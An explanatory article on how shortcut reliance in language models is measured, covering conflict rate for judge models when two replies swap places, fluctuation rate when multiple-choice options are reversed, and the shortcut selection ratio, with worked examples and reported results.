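# Measuring shortcut reliance in language models: conflict rate, fluctuation rate and shortcut selection ratio

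## What is shortcut reliance, and how can a test show it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use such models to answer exam questions, classify documents and, increasingly, grade the output of other models. To measure how well a model does one of these tasks, researchers give it a test set, a collection of items with known right answers, and report its accuracy, the share of items it gets right. Accuracy doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers. The model may have relied on a feature that has no bearing on the question but happens to point to the right answer.

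A cue is something in the prompt (the text the model receives) that can sway the answer although it is no evidence for it. Examples are an option's position in a list and a user's remark that the answer is probably B. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue and works on ordinary test items but fails when the cue doesn't match the right answer. This definition goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which is mainly about image recognition, and later work on language models has adopted it with little change. A model relies on a shortcut when the cue helps determine its answer. Reliance is a matter of degree, since a model can combine a cue with real evidence, so that the cue changes the answer only when the evidence is weak.

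Word overlap is a standard example of a shortcut. In natural language inference, a common test of language understanding, a model is given two sentences and must determine whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) starts from the pair "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", for which the right answer is "entailment". A model can reach that answer by working out who paid whom, or by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", its words are the same, so the overlap rule still gives "entailment", which is now wrong because the judge paid the actor.

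The behaviour goes by many names. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a review of work on mostly smaller models, lists "learning bias", "superficial correlations" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

Large language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without retraining. This ability, called in-context learning, gives them a source of shortcuts that earlier systems lacked. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides shortcuts by origin. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences the model has regardless of the examples in the prompt, such as favouring the first or last option. Acquired shortcuts come from the examples. If all the sentences about flowers in the prompt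 are labelled "positive", the model may label the next sentence about flowers positive too, even if it is gloomy.

### Why ordinary accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Two rules that give the same answer on every item of a test get the same score. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also give the right answer on new pictures made the same way, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned location, which became clear only when the network was tested on pictures with the objects in other positions.

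A real test set may not contain enough exceptions to reveal that a model relies on a crude rule. Researchers usually collect one body of items and split it at random into a training set and a test set, so any regularity in the training set is likely to appear in the test set too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason why scores on held-out data tend to overstate how well a model will do in use.

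McCoy and colleagues measured how often the word-overlap rule holds in the training set of MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. Among pairs in which the first sentence contains all the words of the second, they found 2,158 that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. A model that answered "entailment" to all of them would be right about 89 per cent of the time. Even the exceptions do little to discourage the rule, because in 133 of the 261 the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can handle those pairs by adding a second crude rule about negation, without learning to track who did what to whom.

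Such regularities often come from how people write test items. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) calls them systematic gaps and cites a finding by Gururangan and colleagues about SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples, in either the training or the test part, but often occur in its contradictions, even though a pair that mentions a cat can be an entailment.

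Option position strictly fits the definition of a shortcut less well. In a well-shuffled exam the first option is right no more often than the others, so "choose the first option" is a poor rule even on ordinary items. Song and colleagues still count it as a shortcut, and the measures in this field cover it. A preference for the first option lowers accuracy, but the score alone doesn't reveal the cause. The preference makes the model miss some items and gain others where the right answer happens to come first, and the two effects partly cancel in the total.

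### Two ways to expose it

Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from animal psychology, where relying on a shortcut is called "unintended cue learning". Rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart fine shades of colour, which surprised the researchers because rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

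A debiased test set contains items written or selected so that a known shortcut does not lead to the right answer. A model that relies on the shortcut therefore loses accuracy. McCoy and colleagues built such a set for word overlap and two related rules. The method produces an accuracy figure that is easy to understand, but it compares scores on two different sets of items. Accuracy may also fall because the new items are harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as rarer sentence structures or unfamiliar vocabulary.

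A paired test asks the same item twice, with one feature changed, and compares the two answers. The subject matter and most of the wording stay the same, so a difference in general difficulty between two collections of items cannot explain the result. Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from software engineering, where testers who don't know a program's correct output can often still say how two outputs should be related. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the approach to in-context learning and describes the same principle, in which the tester checks how the outputs before and after the edit are related without checking whether either is correct.

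Such tests need neither an answer key nor access to the model's internals, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on tweets to airlines that nobody had labelled as positive or negative, and on commercial systems that they could reach only through a paid interface. However, a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice, so agreement between two answers is not evidence that they are right.

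Neither method can show that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts, because a model that ignores one cue may still follow another that the tester did not think of. Gardner and colleagues say their own tests have only negative predictive power, meaning that a failure shows the model lacks the ability being tested, but a pass cannot confirm that the model has it, because nobody can write out every variation of an item. They add that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

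### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

What counts as passing a paired test depends on the edit.

An answer-preserving edit leaves the right answer unchanged, so a reliable model should not change its answer. Ribeiro and colleagues use a tweet in which a customer wants an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" doesn't change how pleased the customer is, so a program that rates the mood of the tweet should return the same rating. Reversing the options of a multiple-choice question also preserves the answer, provided the tester tracks the answer's content and not its letter. For example, if "Paris" moves from A to D, a model that switches from A to D has kept its answer.

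An answer-changing edit alters the right answer, so a reliable model should change its answer too. Gardner and colleagues give the example of a question about whether uniforms should be worn at school, paired with the argument that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to remove. This is an argument against the proposal, but if "worn" is changed to "banned", it becomes an argument in favour. A model that has learned to link this sort of complaint with the label "against" will still answer "against". Gardner and colleagues want such edits to be small so that most of the surface patterns stay the same while the right answer changes. The second version of the judge and actor example also keeps the word overlap but removes the entailment.

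If an edit changes the cue but not the right answer, a change in the model's answer suggests that it relies on the shortcut. If an edit changes the right answer but keeps the cue, an unchanged answer suggests the same. Using both kinds of edit helps because a model that always outputs "entailment" would pass every answer-preserving test, while one that picks labels at random would change its answer often enough to look responsive on many answer-changing tests.

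The edit also has to change the suspected cue. For example, swapping one actor's name for another in both sentences of an inference item doesn't change their word overlap, so a model that relies only on overlap will still pass.

### Where the three measures come from

Researchers quantify the results of paired tests with measures that have various names. Song and colleagues mention three within a few lines of their metrics section: conflict rate, fluctuation rate and shortcut selection ratio (SSR). These are separate measures from three papers about different tasks, though a reader could easily take them for variants of one measure.

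Wang, Li and colleagues introduced conflict rate in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023). It measures how often a judge model, a language model that decides which of two responses to the same question is better, changes its verdict when the responses swap places. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the measure in the same way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows that the problem persists, reporting a marked preference for the response shown first in one of the two judge models it covers.

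Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced fluctuation rate for multiple-choice questions in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. They reverse the order of the options, the letters attached to them, or both, and count the questions on which the model's answer changes. Shortcut selection ratio (SSR) comes from *MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024), which alters questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of more than 12,000 exam questions in 14 subjects. SSR measures how often a model keeps its earlier choice after a better, combined answer is added.

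Song and colleagues treat conflict rate and fluctuation rate as equivalent, which is fair as arithmetic. Both are the share of items for which a model's answer differs between two versions, where the edit preserves the correct answer. A high conflict rate therefore means that the model changed its answer too readily. The shortcut selection ratio (SSR) uses an edit that changes the correct answer and counts the model's answers that stayed the same, so a high SSR means that the model did not change its answers enough.

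The survey has a citation for conflict rate that needs checking before anyone relies on it. It credits the measure to Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. That paper studies a related problem, models' preference for particular option letters, and measures how much a model's success at finding the right answer varies with whether that answer is labelled A, B, C or D. The formula called conflict rate is in Wang and colleagues' paper, which the survey also lists but cites for other points. The two titles begin almost identically, so the error may just be a mixed-up reference number.

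The other slip affects the meaning of SSR, which Song and colleagues describe as the tendency of models to keep their original choices after the introduction of "distracting items". Some MMLU-Pro+ questions do contain distractors, where the added option combines a right answer with a wrong one or combines two wrong ones. But Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues count SSR only on questions that received a new correct option and a further option stating that both the new option and the original answer are correct. On the survey's wording, a model would deserve credit for keeping a correct first choice, because a good model ignores distractors. On the questions that SSR covers, keeping the earlier choice is an error, because that choice is at best half of the full answer.

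## How often does a judge's verdict change when two answers swap places?

Wang and colleagues introduced the conflict rate in 2023, when researchers had just begun using OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT to compare chat assistants' replies because human graders are slow and expensive. Their experiment compared the replies of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with those of ChatGPT and Alpaca-13B on 80 questions from the test set released with Vicuna. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each judged both match-ups, so ChatGPT judged its own replies in one of them.

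The judge saw the question, then the reply of "Assistant 1", then the reply of "Assistant 2". The prompt asked for an overall score from 1 to 10 for each reply, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, followed by an explanation. It also told the judge to make sure that the order of the replies did not affect its judgment. The researchers then swapped the two replies and asked again. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, to 0, so most of the differences between the two runs should come from the swap. (A later section deals with the variation that remains.)

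### From scores to a conflict rate

In each run, the judge scores both replies, and the two scores determine the verdict on one of them, say Vicuna's. Vicuna wins if its score is higher, ties if the scores are equal and loses if its score is lower. As with option letters, the verdict follows the reply rather than its position, so a judge that gives "Assistant 1" the higher score in both runs has changed its verdict.

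With N questions, the formula is:

conflict rate = (1/N) × Σ I(vᵢ ≠ wᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the verdict on question i in the original order and wᵢ is the verdict after the swap. The function I equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. The sum is the number of questions on which the verdict changed, and dividing it by N gives the share.

The conflict rate counts a tie as a separate verdict, alongside a win and a loss. Wang and colleagues define these three verdicts only when they introduce a second measure, but they use the same notation for both measures. Two runs with three possible verdicts each can combine in nine ways, of which three are consistent and six are conflicts. Two of the six conflicts are full reversals between a win and a loss, and the other four move into or out of a tie. The conflict rate doesn't measure how far the scores move. If Vicuna leads 8–7 in one run and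 ties 7–7 in the other, that is one conflict, the same as a swing from 9–3 to 3–9. A lead that shrinks from 9–4 to 7–6 is not a conflict, because the verdict stays the same.

### What the 2023 experiment found

The win counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when first | Vicuna's wins when second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
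| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 41 (51.3%) | 19 (23.8%) | 37 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 74 (92.5%) | 74 (92.5%) | 4 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2 (2.5%) | 66 (82.5%) | 66 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 30 (37.5%) | 72 (90%) | 42 (52.5%) |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first reply and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, changing the order of the replies could make Vicuna appear either better than ChatGPT or far worse.

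When ChatGPT judged Vicuna against Alpaca, every conflict favoured the second slot. Vicuna's wins rose from 30 to 72 when its replies moved to that slot. Each question can add only one win, so at least 42 verdicts must have turned into wins. Only 42 verdicts changed in total, so none changed in the other direction.

Four of GPT-4's verdicts on Vicuna and Alpaca changed when the answers swapped places, but Vicuna won 74 questions in each order, so comparing its win rates would not reveal the changes. Vicuna may have lost one or two wins and gained as many on other questions, or some verdicts may have moved between a tie and a loss.

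GPT-4's verdicts on Vicuna and ChatGPT lie between these cases. Vicuna had 22 fewer wins in the second slot than in the first, but 37 verdicts changed. The other 15 changes either cancelled out in the win count or moved between a tie and a loss, which the win count ignores. The conflict rate can never be smaller than the difference between the two win rates, but it can be a good deal larger. (A later section shows that the same bookkeeping links changed answers to accuracy.)

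### Why close pairs produce most of the conflicts

GPT-4's conflict rate was 46.3 per cent when it compared Vicuna's replies with ChatGPT's, but 5.0 per cent when it compared the same Vicuna replies with Alpaca's, using the same questions and prompt. According to Wang and colleagues, this is probably because Vicuna's replies were so much better than Alpaca's that GPT-4's preference for one position was too weak to change its verdict. Vicuna's and ChatGPT's replies were much closer in quality. Three of the researchers graded those replies by hand, and each agreed with the group's majority verdict on only 69 to 76 per cent of the questions, even though their own vote counted towards it.

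Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, put this idea into a small model. Let θ be the judge's preference for reply A over reply B on the merits, and let β be a bonus for whichever reply comes first. The judge leans towards A by θ + β when A comes first and by θ − β when A comes second, and a negative sum means that it leans towards B. With a bonus of 1 and a preference of 3, the sums are 4 and 2, so A wins in both orders. With the same bonus and a preference of 0.5, they are 1.5 and −0.5, so A wins from the first slot and loses from the second. The swap reverses the judge's leaning whenever the bonus is larger than the preference. (In the full model the judge can also declare a tie, and the sums set the probability of each verdict, so a reversal is likely and not certain.)

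The scores in the 2023 experiment fit this account. Wang and colleagues grouped the questions by the gap between the two answers' scores. GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on the order when the gap was one point or less and were fairly stable when it was three points or more. Part of this is arithmetic, since a one-point change in one score can turn a one-point lead into a tie, which counts as a conflict. The gap also seems to come from the judge's own scores, which makes it a weak measure of the real difference in quality.

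*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) provides cleaner evidence because it tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.6, about 30 per cent of verdicts changed after an edit, against 3 per cent when the probability was above 0.9. These figures combine swapping the answers with several other edits, such as adding a claim that most people prefer one of the replies. They exclude emotional rewrites and fake citations added to the better reply, because those edits changed even confident verdicts.

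A judge's conflict rate depends on the pairs it judges as well as on the judge. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) reports that four small open models changed between 31.5 and 50.4 per cent of their verdicts when the answers swapped places in pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for judge models. On pairs from another benchmark, MT-Bench, each model changed its verdict less often, and the rates ranged from 17.2 to 37.9 per cent. Two judges can therefore be compared fairly only on the same pairs. A low rate on pairs where one answer is clearly better is weak evidence of how a judge will behave when two systems are nearly equal, which is often when people most want a judge.

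Individual conflicts can still show which questions are worth checking again. Wang and colleagues collected several verdicts per question in both orders and passed the 20 per cent of questions with the most mixed verdicts to human graders. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5 to 73.8 per cent. Some of that gain was automatic, since the result included human verdicts on those questions. But in a test with ChatGPT as the judge, choosing questions this way worked better than choosing them at random or choosing them from the same number of verdicts in only one order.

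The prompt also affects the conflict rate. When ChatGPT compared replies from Vicuna and ChatGPT, its conflict rate fell from 82.5 to 50.0 per cent when it named the better assistant or answered "Same" instead of giving scores. The rate was 35.0 per cent when it gave scores after writing an explanation and three such runs were combined. The judge, the questions and the replies were the same throughout, so a published conflict rate is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

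### Swap consistency in MT-Bench

Other papers instead report the share of verdicts that stay the same after the swap. The best-known figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), whose first author is not the Zheng of the multiple-choice paper mentioned earlier. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. For the swap test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave 80 pairs of similar replies. The judge could prefer either reply or declare a tie.

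GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0 per cent of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2 per cent and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, on 23.8 per cent. The conflict rate is the percentage left after subtracting both the consistent verdicts and the replies in the wrong format, which the paper counts separately. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot on 75.0 per cent of the pairs and produced an unusable reply on 1.2 per cent, so its conflict rate is 75.0 per cent rather than 76.2. GPT-4 had no format errors, and its conflict rate is 35.0 per cent, with 30.0 per cent favouring the first slot and 5.0 per cent the second.

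The two replies in each pair are about as similar as they can be, and Zheng and colleagues note that even people sometimes can't tell them apart. A tie in both orders would be the sensible verdict for many of these pairs. The judges always declared a tie when the replies were identical, but small differences in wording were enough to make the verdict depend on position.

The paper also measures the effect of the quality gap more directly than the score-based test does. GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's replies with those of three other models, using the same prompt each time. Its verdicts were consistent across both orders on 67.5 per cent of the questions against Claude-v1, 73.8 per cent against Vicuna-13B and 98.8 per cent against LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. The order effect almost disappeared when the two models differed greatly in quality.

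Consistency also varied by subject. It was 86 per cent on mathematics and coding questions, but only 42 per cent on writing and 36 per cent on the humanities. High consistency on mathematics does not show that the judges were good at it. In a separate test on ten mathematics questions, with both orders tried, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments.

Raising a judge's consistency does not necessarily improve its judgments. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0 to 77.5 per cent, but its agreement with human graders stayed about the same. The examples raised GPT-3.5's consistency from 46.2 to 55.0 per cent, but also switched its preference from the answer shown first to the one shown second.

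Zheng and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for scores. It made GPT-3.5 more consistent but lowered GPT-4's consistency from 65.0 to 51.2 per cent. In the experiment with Vicuna, ChatGPT, which runs on a version of GPT-3.5, had become more consistent when the prompt changed from scores to a direct comparison. The two papers used different replies and exact wording, so neither format is more consistent in general.

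Swapping two replies can change more than their order. In the standard prompt, the first reply is always labelled "Assistant A", so each reply also changes name when it changes position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8 to 56.2 per cent, and its remaining conflicts mostly favoured the second position. Much of its apparent preference for the first position had been a preference for the name, and a conflict rate alone doesn't show which of the two is present.

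In their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues asked the judge to compare each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and counted a reply as the winner only if it won both times. All other outcomes counted as ties. This prevents a preference for one position from deciding the winner, but it requires twice as many verdicts and produces more ties.

### Judge models in 2026

The strongest general-purpose models now rarely change their verdict when two answers swap places. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues had seven language models judge the same 439 pairs of replies in both orders, on subjects ranging from code to role play. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about 41 per cent of its verdicts and GPT-4o, from 2024, about 26 per cent. Among the newer judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed about 7 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol 5 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 4 per cent.

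Some verdicts also change when a judge reads the same prompt again. After subtracting these changes, the swap accounted for at most 6 percentage points in any of the five 2026 models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. All seven models judged the same pairs, so easier pairs can't explain the difference between the old and new models. The pairs weren't trivial, since the 2026 models picked the reply that the dataset marks as better only 72 to 80 per cent of the time.

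These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the judges in this test could not call a tie, so every conflict is a full reversal. Removing ties could lower the rate, since a judge that would have moved from a win to a tie may now keep its verdict. It could also raise the rate, since a judge that would have called a tie both times may now pick a different winner each time.

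Other recent tests found much larger order effects. Zhang and colleagues had three models compare summaries of news articles in both orders, with ties allowed. The verdict depended on the order for 142 pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 329 with GPT-4o-mini and 908 with Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently out of 1,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 is among the five models with a small order effect in the test by Lukassen and colleagues, but the two tests used different pairs and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the newer model. The results for large commercial models also don't extend to the small open models that changed up to half of their verdicts on JudgeBench. Chance is unlikely to explain those changes, because when Shaik and colleagues tested 100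 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the replies changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model.

Converting a model into a cheaper judge can also bring the order effect back. In the test by Lukassen and colleagues, the swap accounted for 8 to 24 percentage points of changed verdicts in all eight typed decision models, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. One of them, Clef, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B adapted to return probabilities. Clef reached about 14 points, while Qwen3.8-27B itself was among the five models that stayed at or below 6. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the different form of the request or the missing written explanation caused the difference.

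## Do option order and option letters change a model's answers?

When someone shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question, each text gets a new place in the list and a new letter. If a model then changes its answer, either could be the cause. Wei and colleagues use the fluctuation rate to separate the two effects, comparing the answers to a "forward" and a "backward" version of each question:

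fluctuation rate = (1/N) × Σ I(fᵢ ≠ bᵢ)

This is the conflict rate formula with answers in place of verdicts, where fᵢ is the model's answer to question i in the forward version and bᵢ is its answer in the backward version.

The formula doesn't specify whether an "answer" is the letter or the text behind it, but the published rates only make sense if it is the text. Google's PaLM 2 answered about 82 per cent of a set of school science questions correctly, and its rate was 14.6 per cent in a setting that gives every right answer a new letter. Counting changed letters would have given a rate of at least 64 per cent.

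### Three ways to reverse the options

In the question "The vase did not fit in the box because the ___ was too small", option A is "vase", option B is "box", and the right answer is "box". The table shows the choices of two imaginary models on the original question and three reversed versions. One always picks the option listed second, and the other always picks the option labelled B.

| Version | Shown first | Shown second | Model that picks the second option | Model that picks B |
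|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. vase | B. box | box | box |
| Letters reversed | B. vase | A. box | box | vase |
| Order reversed, letters attached | B. box | A. vase | vase | box |
| Contents reversed under fixed letters | A. box | B. vase | vase | vase |

Reversing the letters leaves the texts where they are. Reversing the order moves each text together with its letter. Reversing the contents keeps A above B and swaps the texts, as a teacher would when shuffling an exam. Wei and colleagues call the three settings "token", "order" and "both", since reversing the contents changes both the letter and the position of a text. (A token is a unit of text that a model processes, in this case the letter.)

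None of the three edits changes the correct answer, so a model that understands the sentence would answer "box" every time and have a rate of 0 in each setting. The other two models also get the original question right. The model that picks the second option keeps its answer only when the letters alone change, so its rates are 0, 100 and 100 per cent. The model that picks B keeps its answer only when the letter moves with the text, so its rates are 100, 0 and 100 per cent.

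### The 2024 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested the three settings on six benchmarks. Winogrande has 1,267 fill-in-the-gap questions like the one above, with two options each. Four benchmarks have four options per question: ARC-Challenge (1,165 school science questions), HellaSwag (10,042 items about what happens next in a described scene), MMLU (14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects) and OpenBookQA (500 elementary science questions). MathQA has 2,985 mathematics problems with five options.

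The six models were PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro from Google, GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and three sizes of Meta's open model LLaMA 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they had no worked examples from which a model could pick up a shortcut. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for the commercial models but did not report it for LLaMA 2, so some of LLaMA 2's changed answers may be due to random variation.

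The three commercial models were more sensitive to option order than to option letters in every case but one of 18, PaLM 2 on Winogrande. On MMLU, for example, reversing the letters changed 15.9 per cent of PaLM 2's answers and reversing the order changed 25.6 per cent. The figures were 19.0 and 32.1 per cent for Gemini Pro, and 24.2 and 31.0 per cent for GPT-3.5. The LLaMA 2 models had no consistent pattern. The 7B model was mostly more sensitive to order, while the two larger ones were more sensitive to letters in 9 of 12 cases, usually by a small margin.

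Reversing the contents had the largest effect in 11 of the 18 commercial cases. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that letter and order effects often change answers in the same direction. Some of the margins are tiny. On ARC-Challenge, PaLM 2's rate was 14.60 per cent with the contents reversed and 14.42 per cent with the order reversed, a difference of about two questions.

A benchmark's overall rate can also hide large differences between its parts. PaLM 2 was more sensitive to option order than to option letters on MMLU as a whole, but on the 895 questions in the subject "moral scenarios" it changed 79.6 per cent of its answers when the letters were reversed and 16.2 per cent when the order was reversed. That subject accounts for nearly a third of all the MMLU answers that PaLM 2 changed when the letters were reversed.

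These figures are dated, since all six models are from 2023. Option order still affects the answers of some newer models. Hanna and Feng (2026) report in *A, B, C, or Stable?* that four small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, changed their answers on 20 to 55 per cent of MMLU questions when the options were rotated through every position.

Researchers also disagree about whether letters or positions matter more. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a preference for particular letters was the main cause of models' uneven choices. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated one of their experiments, but the results varied so much between models that the evidence was inconclusive. When the same paper replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols, the models still had preferences, and shuffling the symbols changed those preferences unpredictably. *GYROval* (September 2026), a paper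 on measuring cultural values in language models, still listed the question as contested. The result in 17 out of 18 cases is therefore best read as a finding about three models and one style of prompt.

### Telling a position preference from a letter preference

The Winogrande results are the easiest to interpret because each question has only two options, so a changed answer must be the other option. The accuracy column gives the range across the three settings, and the accuracy for each setting is the mean of the accuracies on the forward and backward versions.

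| Model | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Contents reversed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.27% | 96.57% | 100.00% | 46.7–47.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 88.67% | 3.84% | 99.56% | 43.8–45.4% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 96.30% | 20.08% | 100.00% | 47.6–48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.08% | 29.83% | 40.51% | 54.5–55.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 15.07% | 45.62% | 61.56% | 60.5–61.3% |
| PaLM 2 | 23.92% | 10.34% | 34.58% | 67.5–72.9% |

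LLaMA2-7B's rates are close to the 0, 100 and 100 per cent expected of a model that chooses only by position. LLaMA2-13B's are close to the 100, 0 and 100 per cent expected of a model that chooses only by letter.

Neither accuracy nor the letter counts from the original version reveal this difference. Accuracy stays between 43 and 48 per cent for both models in every setting, which is no better than guessing. In the original version, LLaMA2-7B answered B on 99.9 per cent of the questions and LLaMA2-13B on 99.5 per cent, so from those counts alone both seem to prefer the letter B. The reversed versions show that LLaMA2-7B was choosing the second option, whatever its letter, while LLaMA2-13B followed the letter B when it moved to the top.

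LLaMA2-70B chose A on every original question for which it gave a readable answer. Its rates suggest that it mostly followed the letter, but position also had some influence, since its rate with the order reversed was 20.08 per cent.

The commercial models' answers reflect both these preferences and some understanding of the sentence. PaLM 2's rates for letters and order add up to 34.3 per cent, close to its 34.6 per cent with the contents reversed. For Gemini Pro, the sum is 60.7 per cent and the measured rate is 61.6. This is roughly what one would expect if the letter and position preferences favoured the same answer and their effects added up. For GPT-3.5, the sum is 51.9 per cent but the measured rate is 40.5, so the two preferences may have partly cancelled each other out.

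### Replies without a readable answer

The rates of 100 per cent can be checked against the published accuracy. With two options, a model that switches from one option to the other must be right in one version and wrong in the other. If LLaMA2-7B had done this on all 1,267 questions, it would have given 1,267 right answers across the two versions, a mean accuracy of 50 per cent. Its published accuracy is 46.72 per cent, or 1,184 right answers. The shortfall of 83 means that the model failed to give a valid choice in one or both versions of at least 83 questions.

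The prompt told the models to put the letter of their chosen option in double square brackets. A reply such as a refusal contains no such letter. Wei and colleagues do not explain how they counted such replies, but their figures contain some clues.

OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so any percentage calculated over all of them must be a multiple of 0.2. The published accuracies all are, but PaLM 2's fluctuation rate with the contents reversed is 9.24 per cent, which would fit 46 changed answers out of 498. It seems that unreadable replies were counted as wrong for accuracy but excluded from the fluctuation rate.

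The MMLU figures suggest that unreadable answers were handled differently there. In subjects with exactly 100 questions, the rates are whole percentages, even for LLaMA2-7B, so no questions seem to be missing. In moral scenarios, LLaMA2-7B was right only 6.0 per cent of the time with the order reversed, whereas guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent. Its fluctuation rate there was 2.0 per cent, which would normally suggest a very stable model. More likely, it gave no readable answer to most of these questions, and two unreadable replies counted as the same answer.

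The treatment of unreadable replies can change the result considerably. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two versions, 10 questions each have one unreadable reply, and the answer changes on 18 of the other 90. The rate is 20 per cent if the 10 questions are left out, 18 per cent if they are counted as unchanged, and 28 per cent if they are counted as changed. According to *ABCD* (2026), standard test protocols replace an answer that they cannot match to an option with a randomly chosen option. With four options, the random answer would differ from the readable one about three times in four, so the rate would be about 25.5 per cent.

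Hanna and Feng state that they count an unreadable answer as wrong when they calculate accuracy and leave it out when they calculate the rate of changed answers. Accuracy and the rate of changed answers therefore cover slightly different sets of answers, and they warn that this can make comparisons unreliable when many replies are unreadable. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave readable answers to 1,105 of their 1,140 MMLU questions, so its accuracy was 84.5 per cent of all questions but about 87 per cent of those it answered readably. Their rule can also miss instability, because a question with only one readable answer cannot count as changed.

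### Harder questions and higher rates

Wei and colleagues noticed that models tended to have lower fluctuation rates on the benchmarks where they were more accurate. They tested this by comparing accuracy and fluctuation across the 57 MMLU subjects. The three commercial models and LLaMA2-70B changed their answers more often in harder subjects. With the option contents reversed, PaLM 2 answered 90.4 per cent of high school government and politics questions correctly and changed 7.8 per cent of its answers. In high school mathematics, it answered 30.6 per cent correctly and changed 63.3 per cent.

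Their explanation is that models are more confident about easier questions, much as judge models were steadier on pairs with a clear winner. (Part of the link between accuracy and changed answers is arithmetic, which a later section covers.)

The pattern was weak or absent in the smallest models. LLaMA2-7B changed 69.9 per cent of its answers in government and politics and 76.3 per cent in mathematics, although its accuracy fell from 43.0 to 17.2 per cent between the two subjects. LLaMA2-13B followed the expected pattern only when the option contents were reversed. Wei and colleagues point out that subjects easy for strong models are still hard for these two, so there were few easy subjects to compare.

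Unreadable replies may also weaken the measured link between difficulty and fluctuation, even if the model is less stable on harder questions. If two unreadable replies count as the same answer, a subject with many of them will have both a low accuracy and a low fluctuation rate, as moral scenarios did for LLaMA2-7B.

### What two orderings miss

Two options have two possible orders, four have 24 and five have 120, but a fluctuation rate compares only two orders. Any question whose answer changes between those two would also count as changed in a test of all the orders, so the fluctuation rate with the contents reversed equals or underestimates the share of questions whose answer depends on the order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) makes this point about two-order rates in general.

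Reversing four options also swaps the texts at A and D and the texts at B and C. If a model favors B and C equally, a text in either position benefits from this preference before and after the reversal.

For example, suppose a model gives 2 points to the text at A and 1.5 to the text at B, with the other two far behind, and adds 1 point to whatever is at B or C. It picks the text at B, by 2.5 to 2. Reversing the order moves that text to C and the text from A to D, so the scores and the model's choice stay the same, and the fluctuation rate counts the question as stable. If every text had moved down one place instead, the text from A would have been at B, and the model would have picked it by 3 to 2.5.

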